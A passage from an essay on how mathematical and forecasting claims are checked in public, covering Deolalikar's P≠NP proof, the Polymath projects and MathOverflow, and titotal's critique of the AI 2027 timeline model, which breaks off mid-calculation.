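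By 11 August Tao had divided the question of whether the proof was correct into three. He answered that the proof could not work after minor changes and probably could not work after major ones. He considered the third question, whether the general strategy could ever separate any interesting classes of problems, still unresolved. That question gave people a reason to continue even if they had no hope for the proof itself.

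Immerman, whose theorem Deolalikar was using, sent him a two-page letter identifying two mistakes. Lipton published it on 12 August in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?* (2010). First, Deolalikar assumed that because the final answer to a k-SAT instance does not depend on the order of the variables, no intermediate stage of the computation depends on it either. Immerman gave a counterexample in which every stage uses the order. Second, Deolalikar allowed the stages to build only relations about single elements, whereas polynomial-time algorithms in general need relations among several. With both restrictions, the language expresses only part of P, so even if the rest of the proof were correct, it would show only that k-SAT lies outside some class smaller than P.

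These mistakes also help to explain the trouble with k-XORSAT. Anuj Dawar, an expert on this kind of logic, noted in the thread that the restricted language cannot express XOR-SAT, or even whether the number of items is odd. An argument that treats this language as the whole of P will wrongly make k-XORSAT look hard, so the logicians had found the source of the error that the quick test detected.

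Others found the problem before Immerman. *P NP buzz* (Urquhart, 2010) credits Dawar, Albert Atserias and Steven Lindell with raising very similar objections before the letter appeared. Paul Christiano had raised the point about single elements as early as 9 August, and Dawar raised the one about order on Lipton's blog on 11 August. Venkatasubramanian thought the objection was stronger because several specialists had found the same flaw independently.

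On Saturday 14 August Tao found a third error, in the part of the paper that drew on statistical physics. An algorithm for k-SAT uses many working variables besides the original ones. Deolalikar had in effect assumed that if all the variables together have a simple description, the original ones alone have one too. But ignoring some of the variables, which mathematicians call projection, can make a description more complicated. Regan's chapter illustrates this with a six-faced solid that casts an eight-sided shadow.

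| Objection | Who raised it, and when | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The logical language captures only part of P | Regan, as a suspicion, 8 August; Christiano, 9 August; Dawar, 11 August; Immerman, 12 August | Deolalikar changed this part of the argument |
| The easy problem k-XORSAT has similar clusters | Moore, 9 August, and more fully on 10 August | Deolalikar replied on 11 August; critics found the reply circular |
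| Hard instances may begin later than clusters do | Moore and Alif Wahid, 9 August | Moore noted that the gap nearly vanishes for large k |
| The shape of a solution set does not make a problem hard | Williams, by 9 August | Williams sharpened it into the all-zeros example |
| Projection can turn a simple description into a complex one | Tao, 14 August | Participants judged it the deepest flaw |

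The experts gave up on the proof in stages. In the early hours of 13 August, after Immerman's letter, a participant changed the answer to Tao's second question to a definite no. Two days later, Lipton and Regan reported in *The P≠NP "Proof" Is One Week Old* (2010) that the answer to the third was most probably no as well. They treated Immerman's objection as the one that might be fatal, but a pseudonymous commenter, vloodin, replied that Deolalikar could get round it and that only the error about projection was beyond repair.

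Another participant, apparently Tao, agreed with vloodin and compared the paper to a blueprint for a revolutionary car. In this comparison, Immerman had found faulty wiring in the engine, and the inventor had offered to replace it. The k-XORSAT objection was like noticing that the car would run equally well on tap water, and being told that everyone knows cars can't run on water. Tao's latest discovery was like finding that the fuel didn't go to the engine at all.

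### The author's replies

Deolalikar corresponded with Lipton and revised the paper several times, but unlike Nelson, who argued with Tao a year later, he did not argue with his critics in the thread. One reader checked the third draft against the wiki's list of misprints in the second and found most of them still there. On 13 August Deolalikar wrote to the original 22 recipients that he had fixed the logical part. He then posted a three-page synopsis saying he no longer needed one of the properties Immerman had criticised. Lipton and Regan were disappointed because he had not shown that the class in his proof was really P.

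Deolalikar then took the drafts off his website and said he would send a full version to a journal. In September a commenter on Lipton's blog reported hearing from Immerman that Deolalikar had submitted it. A commenter on Lipton's *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later* (2011) proposed treating Deolalikar's refusal to circulate the corrected paper as a withdrawal in practice. By 2013, according to Regan's chapter, the manuscript had grown to 200 pages without much new content, and Deolalikar had neither withdrawn the claim nor published the revision.

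At this stage of a check, failure usually shows when the author answers a specific objection with a promise about the next draft, or answers an easier, related question instead. Deolalikar may have believed everything he said in his replies. But readers can check whether an objection has been answered by looking for the page and line that changed, and in this case the public had no such page to look at.

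### The person who keeps track

By Tuesday the first two posts had 205 and 127 comments, too many for a newcomer to read before contributing. Regan had started on Monday by reading the paper over lunch, hoping to get something new out of the part about clusters. After that, he spent most of his time organising what other people had found. He checked that the blog and the wiki agreed, answered questions, and helped Lipton write a new post nearly every day, partly to give each discussion a fresh page.

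The history of the logical flaw shows why good summaries matter. A participant called Citizen II observed that people had pointed out the flaw very early, but that it took a long time for anyone to notice or to explain it in a way everyone understood. Immerman's letter succeeded partly because he was an authority and explained the mistake clearly. But it also had its own post, while Christiano's version was the 53rd comment on somebody else's blog. When a thread lacks a good summary, people keep rediscovering the same objection, and an author can honestly say they never saw it.

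Summarisers also make mistakes that affect everyone who relies on them. Lipton and Regan left out k-XORSAT on 9 August and gave projection too little weight on 15 August, and commenters corrected them both times. Regan had learned this lesson in 1999, when he wrote a widely praised strategy guide for the thousands of people jointly playing chess against Garry Kasparov online. He admits that the guide led them to choose a losing move. It seems safest for a summary to link to each original objection, as Lipton and Regan's did, so that whoever raised it can dispute the summary.

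Tao's three questions summarised the discussion in a different way, by separating whether the proof worked from whether its approach was promising. Before he posed them, someone who thought the proof was hopeless and someone who liked the idea of combining logic with physics could argue even though their views were compatible.

### Nelson and Mochizuki

Checking Nelson's claim about arithmetic took far fewer people. His outline was short enough for Tao to find the weak step quickly, and Nelson answered the objections himself. Baez copied Tao's first objection into the thread, but little other summarising was necessary.

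Deolalikar's paper was harder to check because readers first had to work out what it claimed. In an earlier message, titled *P NP buzz* and sent on 11 August, Urquhart complained that at least three-quarters of the paper was general remarks or familiar material, and that a crucial proposition had no proof. Russell Impagliazzo, a leading complexity theorist, wanted a list of lemmas that together implied the theorem, so that people could test them one at a time. Without one, critics had to refute every possible reading of a vague passage. The participant who was apparently Tao thought that a precise definition of a "simple" set of solutions would have exposed the problem much sooner, probably to Deolalikar himself.

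Comment threads could not settle whether Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture was correct, even though the problem was famous and the proof had expert readers. In March 2018 the number theorists Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days with Mochizuki in Kyoto. They left convinced that the proof of Corollary 3.12, in the third of his four papers, had a gap that no small change could close. Mochizuki replied that they had simplified his theory by treating distinct copies of the same object as identical, and that this removed what made the theory work.

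In April 2020, Mochizuki's institute announced that its own journal had accepted the papers, and the dispute moved to *Not Even Wrong*, the blog of the Columbia mathematical physicist Peter Woit. Scholze explained the objection at length in the comments and discussed it with Taylor Dupuy, a mathematician who had studied the theory closely. Mochizuki did not take part. The journal published the papers in 2021, and in a review for the database zbMATH that year, Scholze repeated that the argument for the corollary was not a proof.

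Both sides could name the disputed step, but they had no short test that both accepted. Moore could refer to Gaussian elimination, which nobody doubts, but Scholze's objection depended on whether a simplification was legitimate, and judging that required months of work on Mochizuki's theory. The journal had to decide, and its acceptance certified the papers without resolving the disagreement.

Nelson's and Deolalikar's claims had more favourable conditions. Each concerned a question that experts already cared about, and each met an objection that other experts could check in an afternoon. In both cases, people with the right knowledge set aside other work, and somebody put the objection where others would see it. Deolalikar's case also shows that readers can reach a verdict without the author's agreement, although that agreement makes the outcome much clearer.

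### Did the paper deserve the attention?

When Fortnow received the claimed proof of P≠NP by email on 6 August, he looked through it and stopped at a sentence saying that distributions computed by a certain kind of algorithm "must" satisfy a certain model. Many failed proofs of P≠NP assume that an algorithm has to respect the meaning of a problem, when it is free to ignore that meaning entirely. Fortnow filed the paper with many others in a folder called "Why Me?". On 16 August he wrote in *But This One Is Different* that he should have been more negative in public.

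Impagliazzo had made a similar complaint on 11 August. Two or three other claims about P and NP had appeared online that month, and he thought Deolalikar's stood out for social rather than technical reasons, because it had somehow been labelled a serious effort. He thought it was a shame for Tao and Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, to spend the few days they had for complexity theory on a paper with nothing in it.

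Tao replied that the thread had probably saved time overall. Without it, dozens of experts would have heard that others were taking the paper seriously, and each would have read it alone. The public discussion took less time in total, but that time was easier to see. Tao added that the community had also become better at filtering future claims.

A dozen people working for five days each is 60 working days. Tao's argument therefore holds only if the thread saved other experts at least that much work, for instance a day each for 60 people. This is plausible for a paper that was already in the news. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, had offered in *Putting my money where my mouth isn't* to add $200,000 to Deolalikar's prize if he won it. He said there was little point in cancelling a holiday to duplicate what the others were doing. Alexander Razborov, who was dealing with Russian journalists,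 was glad to have the blog to refer them to.

Tao's answer doesn't justify the paper's fame, which made the thread necessary. It became famous because of a leak, an encouraging email from Cook and a hopeful post by Lipton, all before anyone had studied it closely. Little mathematics came out of it either. In 2013 Regan still believed that someone could salvage a publishable paper from Deolalikar's ideas, but he knew of no positive result that had come from them. Fortnow seems to have been right about the paper, though Tao also seems to have been right about what to do once everyone had heard of it.

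Fortnow's quick dismissal also could not have replaced the thread, because it relied on years of experience with failed proofs, and a journalist or a student had no way to tell whether that experience was reliable in this case. Immerman's letter gave reasons that other specialists could check, but it took more work to write, and a field can't produce such a letter for every claim.

### The claims nobody reads

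People remember Nelson and Deolalikar because their claims were remarkable and were checked quickly, which makes public checking look better than it is. A commenter under Fortnow's post mentioned an online list of 59 claimed proofs that P and NP are equal or different, and asked which of them deserved the same treatment. If only one such claim in sixty gets a detailed public examination, we can infer very little from the speed of that examination about what will happen to the other 59.

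Most of the claimed proofs that drew no comments are presumably wrong, and experts may have glanced at several and moved on, as Fortnow did. But readers can't tell this from the absence of comments. In the thread under Immerman's letter, vloodin brought up Louis de Branges, who in the 1980s proved the Bieberbach conjecture, a famous problem in complex analysis. By vloodin's account, few colleagues took the proof seriously, and de Branges had to go to Leningrad to have it checked. It was correct. vloodin complained that mathematicians had later ignored de Branges's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but others disagreed, and one pointed to a published result that contradicted the approach.

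A claimed proof seems more likely to get checked when the problem is famous and the author has standing, even if the check is simple. In 2017 Norbert Blum, a computer scientist at Bonn, claimed to have proved P≠NP. According to Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man*, a user of a mathematics forum wrote to Razborov, on whose work Blum had built, and Razborov said he had found an error. The user only had to send one message to the right person, but an unknown author with an equally checkable proof of a minor theorem might wait years for someone to do the same.

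Such an author can at least make the proof quicker to check. They can follow Impagliazzo's advice and open with a short list of precise lemmas, then say how these imply the theorem. They can also apply Lipton's test before anyone else does, by choosing a similar but false statement and naming the lemma that fails for it. A reader then needs to examine only that lemma to decide whether the rest is worth checking.

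## Correcting errors while the work is under way: Polymath and MathOverflow

In a Polymath project, people read the proof as it is being developed, so they can object to a step within minutes of seeing it, before anything else depends on it. Readers of a finished proof can usually object only after the author has built on the step. Deolalikar had already built a 102-page paper around his treatment of the order of the variables before anyone could question it.

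### How a Polymath project ran

On 27 January 2009, Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group of people could do mathematics together in public. He proposed trying it on a case of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, for which mathematicians had only a difficult proof that borrowed methods from another field. In this case, the theorem concerns strings of length n made up of 1s, 2s and 3s. If n is large enough, any set containing a fixed fraction of these strings, say 1%, includes three like 2113, 2223 and 2333, which agree in some positions and change together from 1 to 2 to 3 in the others. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, or an explanation of why his approach was unlikely to produce one.

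Barany (2010), in *'[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions'*, followed how the group organised itself. Gowers began with twelve ground rules and expanded them to fifteen after several days of discussion. He asked people not to go away and do calculations on paper, because he wanted them to show their thinking as it happened. Participants treated this more as a guide than as a strict rule. The guidelines described the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress" and explicitly allowed people to be wrong: "It's OK for a mathematical thought to be tentative, incomplete, or even incorrect."

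The first replies came on 1 February. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009) reports that they were from the mathematician Jozsef Solymosi, an Arizona high-school teacher named Jason Dyer, and Terence Tao. Gowers numbered the mathematical comments so that later commenters could refer to them exactly and object to a specific claim. When the discussion split between his blog and Tao's, each new thread started at a fresh multiple of 100, so no two of these comments shared a number. The physicist Michael Nielsen set up a wiki for background material, which later also held arguments too long for a comment.

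Within six weeks the group had a convincing outline of a proof. Writing it up took about six months, and the paper appeared under the name D.H.J. Polymath, with the initials taken from the theorem's name.

### What a mistake costs

Participants in these threads had less to lose from a mistake than Deolalikar, who had sent his proof to 22 colleagues. They had not announced a result that they would have to defend, and a wrong idea meant only one wasted comment. The best accounts of what this was like come from the eighth Polymath project, which began in June 2013. Yitang Zhang had just proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000, and the participants set out to understand his argument and lower the number. They lowered it to 4,680. After James Maynard, then at Oxford, found a simpler method, he joined them and they lowered it to 246.

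*The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014) gathers the recollections of ten people who took part or followed along. Gergely Harcos, a number theorist in Budapest, liked to check every line and described himself as an early referee for the project. He also posted several "proofs" of an inequality before finding out that it was false. He called this embarrassing but did not regret it, because the record honestly showed how mathematicians work.

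Another participant, Pace Nielsen, realised that a construction the group was attempting would break the parity barrier, a known limit on what this kind of argument can prove. Moore applied the same sort of test to Deolalikar's paper, but Nielsen applied it while the group was still working on the construction. The experts then wrote up some mathematics about the barrier.

Some errors arose because progress made earlier approximations unsound. Zhang's method uses sets of k whole numbers, and a smaller k gives a smaller gap between primes. Zhang had taken k = 3,500,000. One error term in the calculation shrinks exponentially as k grows, so people could ignore it until they had pushed k down to about 6,000. The number theorist János Pintz then found a more efficient way to cut off the calculation, which nearly eliminated the term and brought k down to about 5,000. Ignoring the term had been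 sound for the original k, so even a correct step needs rechecking when the numbers change.

Being allowed to be wrong didn't make participants comfortable straight away. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wished more than once that he could retract something obviously mistaken. Philippe Michel described a "vertiginous feeling" that any mathematician in the world might see an error and that the error would stay there forever. Colleagues told Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have tenure, that they admired his bravery. Maynard thought he had posted more freely because he hadn't realised how many people were reading.

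These are mostly the memories of people who posted. Andrew Gibson, an undergraduate who only read along, suspected many other students had also kept quiet because they had nothing to contribute. The volume therefore provides little evidence about whether anyone noticed a mistake and was too nervous to mention it.

### The windmill and the half-line

Tao also organised shorter "mini-Polymath" projects, in which volunteers solved a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) analysed the third. In 74 minutes, 27 people wrote 174 comments and solved the problem.

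The problem begins with a finite set of points in the plane, no three of them on one line. A line through one of the points turns clockwise about that point until it meets another, which becomes the new pivot. This process, called a windmill, continues forever. The task is to show that for some choice of starting point and line, every point will be the pivot infinitely many times.

Several participants imagined a half-line that extended from its pivot in only one direction, so they produced counterexamples to the statement they were supposed to prove. Martin and Pease suspect that the word "windmill" caused the mistake by making people picture a sail attached to a tower. An equilateral triangle with a fourth point in the centre exposed the misreading.

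The triangle's corners are A, B and C in clockwise order, with A at the top, and its centre is O. A half-line pointing straight up from A turns clockwise until it meets B. It then pivots about B, still turning clockwise, and passes below the triangle to meet C. From C it comes round the left side to A, and it repeats this cycle forever without reaching O. Starting at O doesn't help, because the half-line soon moves to a corner and never returns. The statement would therefore be false if the problem were about half-lines.

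A full line can meet points with either end. If it starts through O with its upper end just to the left of A, it soon meets A and turns about it, and its lower end swings left to C. The next pivots are O, B, A, O, C, B and O, before the line returns to A and the cycle repeats. All four points therefore keep serving as pivots. A badly chosen full line can still go round the outside and miss O, but the problem requires only one starting line that works.

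The four points therefore refuted the statement for some readers and supported it for others. The philosopher Imre Lakatos called the usual way to resolve such a disagreement "monster-adjusting": people keep the conjecture and clarify a definition so that the apparent counterexample no longer contradicts it. That was right here, but everyone already trusted the Olympiad to have set a true statement. Speculative research has no such assurance, and an author can use the same move to avoid admitting an error. It is safer to ask the author and the objector to write down what they each mean by the disputed term before either changes it.

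Examples and counterexamples made up 33% of the comments, the largest share. Conjectures made up 20%, proof strategies 14% and new concepts 10%. The remaining 23% were clarifications, cross-references and social remarks. Someone who looked for evidence of checking only in the comments about the proof might miss the triangle, which was more useful than most of those comments.

### Corrections on MathOverflow

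People on MathOverflow mostly ask for things that someone else may already know. In a companion paper, *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, Martin and Pease (2013) studied 100 questions about group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, from July 2010 and April 2011. Ninety received a full or partial answer. In 37% of the discussions, someone pointed out an error or noticed their own, and the person who had made it politely accepted the correction. People often invited correction in their answers with phrases such as "I may be wrong but...".

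The figure leaves out cases in which a questioner asked whether a conjecture was true and somebody refuted it. Martin and Pease also say they looked only at discussions of error and "have no idea how many actual errors there are!" The result would be about 37% if 40% of the discussions contained an error and users caught nearly all of them, or if 90% did and users caught two in five. The sample is also small and covers one field in two months. Even if it were random, the margin of error would be nine or ten percentage points either way.

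One exchange they reproduce shows how casual this checking can be. A user had asked about long chains of subgroups, and Derek Holt, a group theorist, explained how to build them using an odd prime q. Forty-one minutes later, another user asked why q had to be odd and suggested a way to allow q = 2. Holt replied that it need not be odd. His construction had been correct, but the question removed an unnecessary condition, and the person asking did not have to claim that Holt was wrong.

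The original questioner then wrote that he would take Holt's word for it for now and convince himself later. It is reasonable to treat an expert's answer this way, but anyone counting thanks and acceptances as checks would have counted this one before the questioner had checked the answer.

### Who steered and who contributed

The first Polymath project was open to everyone, but a few people did much of the work. Michael Nielsen counted 23 people who had made notable mathematical contributions by late March 2009. *The polymath project* (Cranshaw and Kittur, 2011) analyses who contributed what and how the leaders steered the project. *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (Pease, Martin and colleagues, 2020) summarises that study's methods and findings.

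Cranshaw and Kittur mapped which comments referred to which others, and used the project's own timeline to identify milestones. Gowers and Tao stood out as leaders, and a third person may have been one too. They contributed a great deal of mathematics, summarised progress, said publicly which earlier ideas mattered and suggested where to go next. A few participants wrote very little but made very important comments. Seniority, which Cranshaw and Kittur estimated from citation counts, did not correlate with the amount or importance of people's contributions.

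This supports letting unknown readers take part, although Pease and colleagues wanted more justification for the measures. One measure of a comment's importance was the number of comments that followed it, but a confusing mistake can also attract many replies.

Leaders also had to decide how to divide the work. One division that went well had Tao's group calculate exact values for small cases while Gowers's group pursued the general theorem. Attempts to divide work within each group mostly failed, except for a reading group that Tao started for background material. Barany found that frequent assessments by Gowers and Tao helped others see which ideas were promising. Such assessments make a long thread usable, but they also mean that an objection the leaders overlook may get little attention.

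*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) compared the research projects with the mini-Polymaths. Dozens of people took part in both, which makes the comparison more informative. In the research projects, a smaller group accounted for more of the activity. Participants in these projects also replied to each other more often than expected, so they were holding conversations and not just responding to a leader.

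The research comments were also more polite. They contained more hedges, words like "perhaps" that soften a claim, but hedges made up a slightly smaller share of their words. A higher density of hedges therefore doesn't explain the extra politeness. The comparison can't establish the cause, because an open problem and an Olympiad puzzle also differ in pace and in how long people have to get to know each other.

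Kloumann and colleagues then tested whether algorithms and graduate students in applied mathematics could recognise breakthroughs from the comments alone, using comments that participants had marked as highlights. The best algorithms did better than simple baselines and about as well as the students. Features of the comment itself were more helpful than the discussion before and after it, so a moderator who waits to see which comments get a reaction may be using the weaker signal. However, the study was about breakthroughs, and fatal objections may be easier or harder to recognise.

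In *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021) looked for the influence of occasional contributors in five projects. In four of them, the most active 10% of users wrote about 80% of the posts. In the other, Polymath 4, the most active 20% wrote that share.

To measure influence, they compared the mathematical terms in each post with those in other posts. They gave each post a score of

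I = −ξ log ν,

where ν is its average similarity to earlier posts, with less weight on posts further away in time, and ξ is its average similarity to later ones. A post scores highly if it introduces terms that were new to the discussion and that others then take up. Gargiulo and colleagues called the top quarter of posts innovative and asked which groups wrote more of these than their number of posts would predict.

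| Polymath project | Subject | Posts | Users | Who was most innovative for their number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Density Hales–Jewett theorem | 1,867 | 118 | The most active users |
| 4 | Fast ways to find primes | 545 | 63 | The most active users |
| 5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | 2,586 | 107 | Occasional contributors |
| 8 | Gaps between primes | 3,363 | 199 | The most active users |
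| 15 | De Bruijn–Newman constant | 1,021 | 57 | The next most active group |

Occasional contributors can change the direction of a project, but in three of the five projects the most active users did so more than expected. A bad idea that everybody discussed for a week can also score as high as a good one. Who replied to whom may matter more for error correction, because active users replied to each other, and occasional users to each other, more often than they would have by chance. An occasional user who spots a mistake may therefore discuss it with another occasional user while the people writing the proof carry on.

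### Scattered arguments and stalled projects

A thread that records every small step produces a lot of text. The first project drew more than 20 comments a day, and one participant complained that it was "awfully tough to keep up" with Gowers and Tao. Martin and Pease put the discussion at 800 comments by its end and note that newcomers found them hard to untangle and that anyone would have found it hard to turn them into a paper. Michael Nielsen had counted more than 1,000 mathematical comments by late March, and the larger total in the table covers several more months.

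Cranshaw and Kittur found that the core contributors had joined very early. A newcomer had to work out what to read, learn the background and find something useful to do while the discussion kept moving. These demands make it hard for late arrivals to take part, even though they are valuable as checkers because they haven't absorbed the group's assumptions.

Because the gap-between-primes project was so large, its participants divided the work among five groups, an arrangement Tao compared to a factory production line. Three groups worked on estimates about primes and on combining them, a fourth turned the result into a value of k, and a fifth turned k into a gap between primes. When one group improved its part, the next could use the improvement straight away. Nobody had to understand the whole argument during the research, and when the participants assembled their first paper, they were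 surprised that it was 163 pages long. Wouter Castryck, who worked on the last stage, felt uneasy about being a "coauthor" of a proof he had not understood in every detail.

When people divide up an argument like this, it can contain an error even if each part is correct, because one group may assume a condition that the previous group never proved. A warning sign is that people keep building on a result but nobody can name anyone outside the group that produced it who has worked through it.

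Projects also stalled, sometimes after promising starts, when the ideas ran into obstacles and too few people remained. Gargiulo and colleagues count 15 projects after the first and say that six led to a peer-reviewed paper. The fifth project shows how loosely "led to" can be interpreted. It concerned the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. For any such sequence, can you get a sum as far from zero as you like by choosing a step size d and adding the terms in positions d, 2d, 3d and so on?

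According to Inverse's *Dream Teams*, the project had fizzled out by 2012. Tao proved in 2015 that the answer is yes, and The Aperiodical's *Terence Tao has solved the Erdős discrepancy problem* (2015) reports that an extension of an argument from the project supplied the final ingredient. The thread had preserved useful mathematics for those three years, although anyone judging it in 2013 by whether it had solved the problem would have called it a failure.

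### What the referees found

Referees found mistakes that the Polymath threads had missed. Before the group submitted its first paper on prime gaps, Emmanuel Kowalski, a number theorist at ETH Zurich, read it line by line, redid all the calculations and reproduced every numerical constant. He found one fairly minor mathematical mistake. The journal's referees, who were extremely thorough, then found a few more.

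If "a few" means three, Kowalski's careful reading caught one of the four known mistakes in the draft. The sample is too small to support a general rate, but the result is humbling because he knew the subject well and had set out to check everything. The errors were small, and the count excludes those that participants had already corrected in the threads. The paper had also been through several rounds of proofreading.

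Kowalski thought the number of problems was exceptionally low and credited much of this to Tao's guidance. He warned that a paper of similar length could have serious errors if its authors wrote their sections independently and nobody was firmly in charge. The participants later cut the paper to 107 pages, partly in response to the referees and partly because research on the subject had advanced.

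The paper on finding primes got through review more easily. Tao (2011), in *Polymath4*, reported that the referee liked the result but wanted a fair number of changes to the exposition. Tao made them within about a day and invited the other contributors to suggest more. The journal accepted the paper that month. Referees miss errors too, so a clean report does not prove that a paper has none. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals and found that mathematicians readily acknowledge this.

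### Using the same habits on finished work

Several of these habits would work as well in a thread under a finished paper. Authors can number their claims, and critics can make one objection at a time and say which claim it concerns. A critic who isn't sure can ask why a condition is necessary, as the MathOverflow user asked Holt. Somebody can write regular summaries, although someone other than the author should probably summarize a disputed paper.

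Polymath's rule against going away to calculate should not carry over to checking finished proofs. The rule helped people share ideas early, but Kowalski found a mistake by working through a fixed text at his own pace. Kloumann and colleagues also wondered whether rapid posting had made the collaboration less natural, since mathematicians often need long periods of thought on their own. Someone reading a finished proof may need a week before writing anything useful.

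The motives are different too. Polymath participants corrected each other because they all wanted the proof to work, and they shared the credit when it did. A critic of someone else's paper has less to gain from a correction, and the paper's author has more to lose. Rules about politeness or tentativeness can't fully recreate a setting where a mistake invalidates only a comment.

Authors can get some of that benefit by posting earlier. If they post a doubtful lemma before announcing the theorem that depends on it, readers can test it while it is still easy to abandon. Nelson partly did this in 2011 by publishing an outline of his book before finishing it. This let Tao find the error early, but Nelson had already told people that arithmetic was inconsistent.

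## Checking an argument or a forecast on alignment forums

A forecast about AI usually mixes calculations that a reader can check today with judgements that nobody can test for years. One of the best-documented attempts to check such a forecast in public began in 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027 and then may kill everyone, depending on what governments do. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

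Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks. The scenario also had five research supplements, and in June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal posted a critique of the one on timelines. The critique was nearly as long as the supplement, and Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, had looked it over for factual errors before titotal posted it.

### How the timeline model worked

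The supplement predicted when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, used two models. The simpler one starts from measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems on software tasks and records how long the same tasks take skilled people. A system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person an hour. In early 2025 the best public system had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

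The model extends this horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put the required horizon at about six weeks, and Lifland put it at ten years. On the model's exponential curve, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. On its superexponential curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters gave each curve a probability of roughly 40 to 45% and assigned most of the remainder to slower growth. They then sped up progress on every curve to account for AI helping with AI research, an adjustment they called intermediate speedups.

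### A curve that hardly depends on where it starts

Titotal's most striking objection was that the superexponential curve reaches infinity on a fixed date, whatever AI can do today. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, then n doublings take

T(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

With T = 4.5 and r = 0.9, the total never exceeds 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, no matter how many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months from any starting point.

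Suppose a working year has 2,000 hours. A ten-year task is then 80,000 times as long as a 15-minute one, which is about 16.3 doublings. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds another 35.8. Leaving out the speedups, the times needed to reach Lifland's ten years are:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential curve | Superexponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
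| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Making AI sixty billion times worse at the start delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by more than 13 years on the exponential curve, but by only about eight months on the superexponential one. A Reddit user had already tried the same change in the forecast's full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answered this point six months later. It argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. If we run the 10% rule backwards from 15 minutes, a 15-nanosecond system would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

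This is a good answer to the charge of absurdity, but the forecast still depends heavily on the 10% figure. The original model had no range for this figure and little justification for it. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, AI would reach Lifland's threshold in 51 months, while at 15% it would take 28. METR's 11 data points could not settle the matter either, since titotal fitted two different curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

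### What the authors conceded and what they disputed

Lifland replied in the comments, speaking for Kokotajlo as well. The reply dealt with titotal's main objections in three ways.

| Titotal's objection | First reply, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| The graph the authors published did not come from their model | Conceded, with an apology |
| One argument for the superexponential curve supports the opposite conclusion | Conceded; the authors withdrew it |
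| The forecasts for a benchmark clash with the time-horizon forecasts | Conceded |
| The superexponential curve has too little support | Disputed |
| The forecasters used their own judgement where they had data | Disputed |
| The intermediate speedups imply false things about the past | Not answered |

The concessions were about things both sides could look up or work out. For example, the authors had argued that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to, and that this was a sign of accelerating progress. But if older models waited longer for release, companies had finished them earlier than their release dates suggest, so the same progress had taken more time and the true trend was slower.

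The second, more complex model started from RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering tasks. The supplement showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. Titotal first wrote that the supplement left these dates out, then found them in a table, corrected the critique and apologised. The forecasters paid titotal $500 under a bounty scheme for reporting errors.

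The use of judgement was harder to settle. Titotal had fitted the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve by computer and got about 0.5. Lifland replied that this made no sense, because METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0. That was a good reason to overrule the fit, but it didn't establish that the authors' ceiling of 2.0 was right.

The two sides also disagreed about what an infinite time horizon would mean. Titotal took it to mean success at a task that would take a human forever, which seemed unreasonable. The AI Futures Project replied that it only requires an AI to succeed often enough at every task humans can do, however long the task takes them. If an AI will reach that point with a finite amount of computing power, the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. This argument doesn't show when the faster growth begins. Lifland's own estimates of the difficulty of successive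 doublings suggested that the model's curve was too steep at short horizons.

Titotal's criticism led the team to develop their reasons for expecting superexponential growth, and by December they thought they should have given it more than their original 45%.

Another reader objected in the thread that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to fit the authors' intuitions. Lifland partly agreed, but hesitated to add a disclaimer in case people without experience of such forecasts dismissed the work entirely. The team later added one, stating that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Readers of the supplement could then see that they were relying on the team's judgement, although nobody had settled whether it was good.

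### The objection that went unanswered

Lifland replied in June that they had not had a chance to study the section on intermediate speedups and probably would not get to it, but said the speedup "seems pretty reasonable intuitively". That section turned out to contain evidence of a bug that had moved the forecasted date nine months earlier.

The model multiplied the speed of AI research by a factor that rose from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Titotal ran the formula backwards and got a factor of around 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools had made research slower than it would have been without them. Jurkovic's own estimate was that such tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30% between 2022 and 2024.

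Titotal thought the formula was simply unjustified. When the team finally looked, they found that the code did not do what Lifland had intended. Halfway to the superhuman coder, it used the geometric mean of the two factors:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part above 1, which is AI's contribution:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

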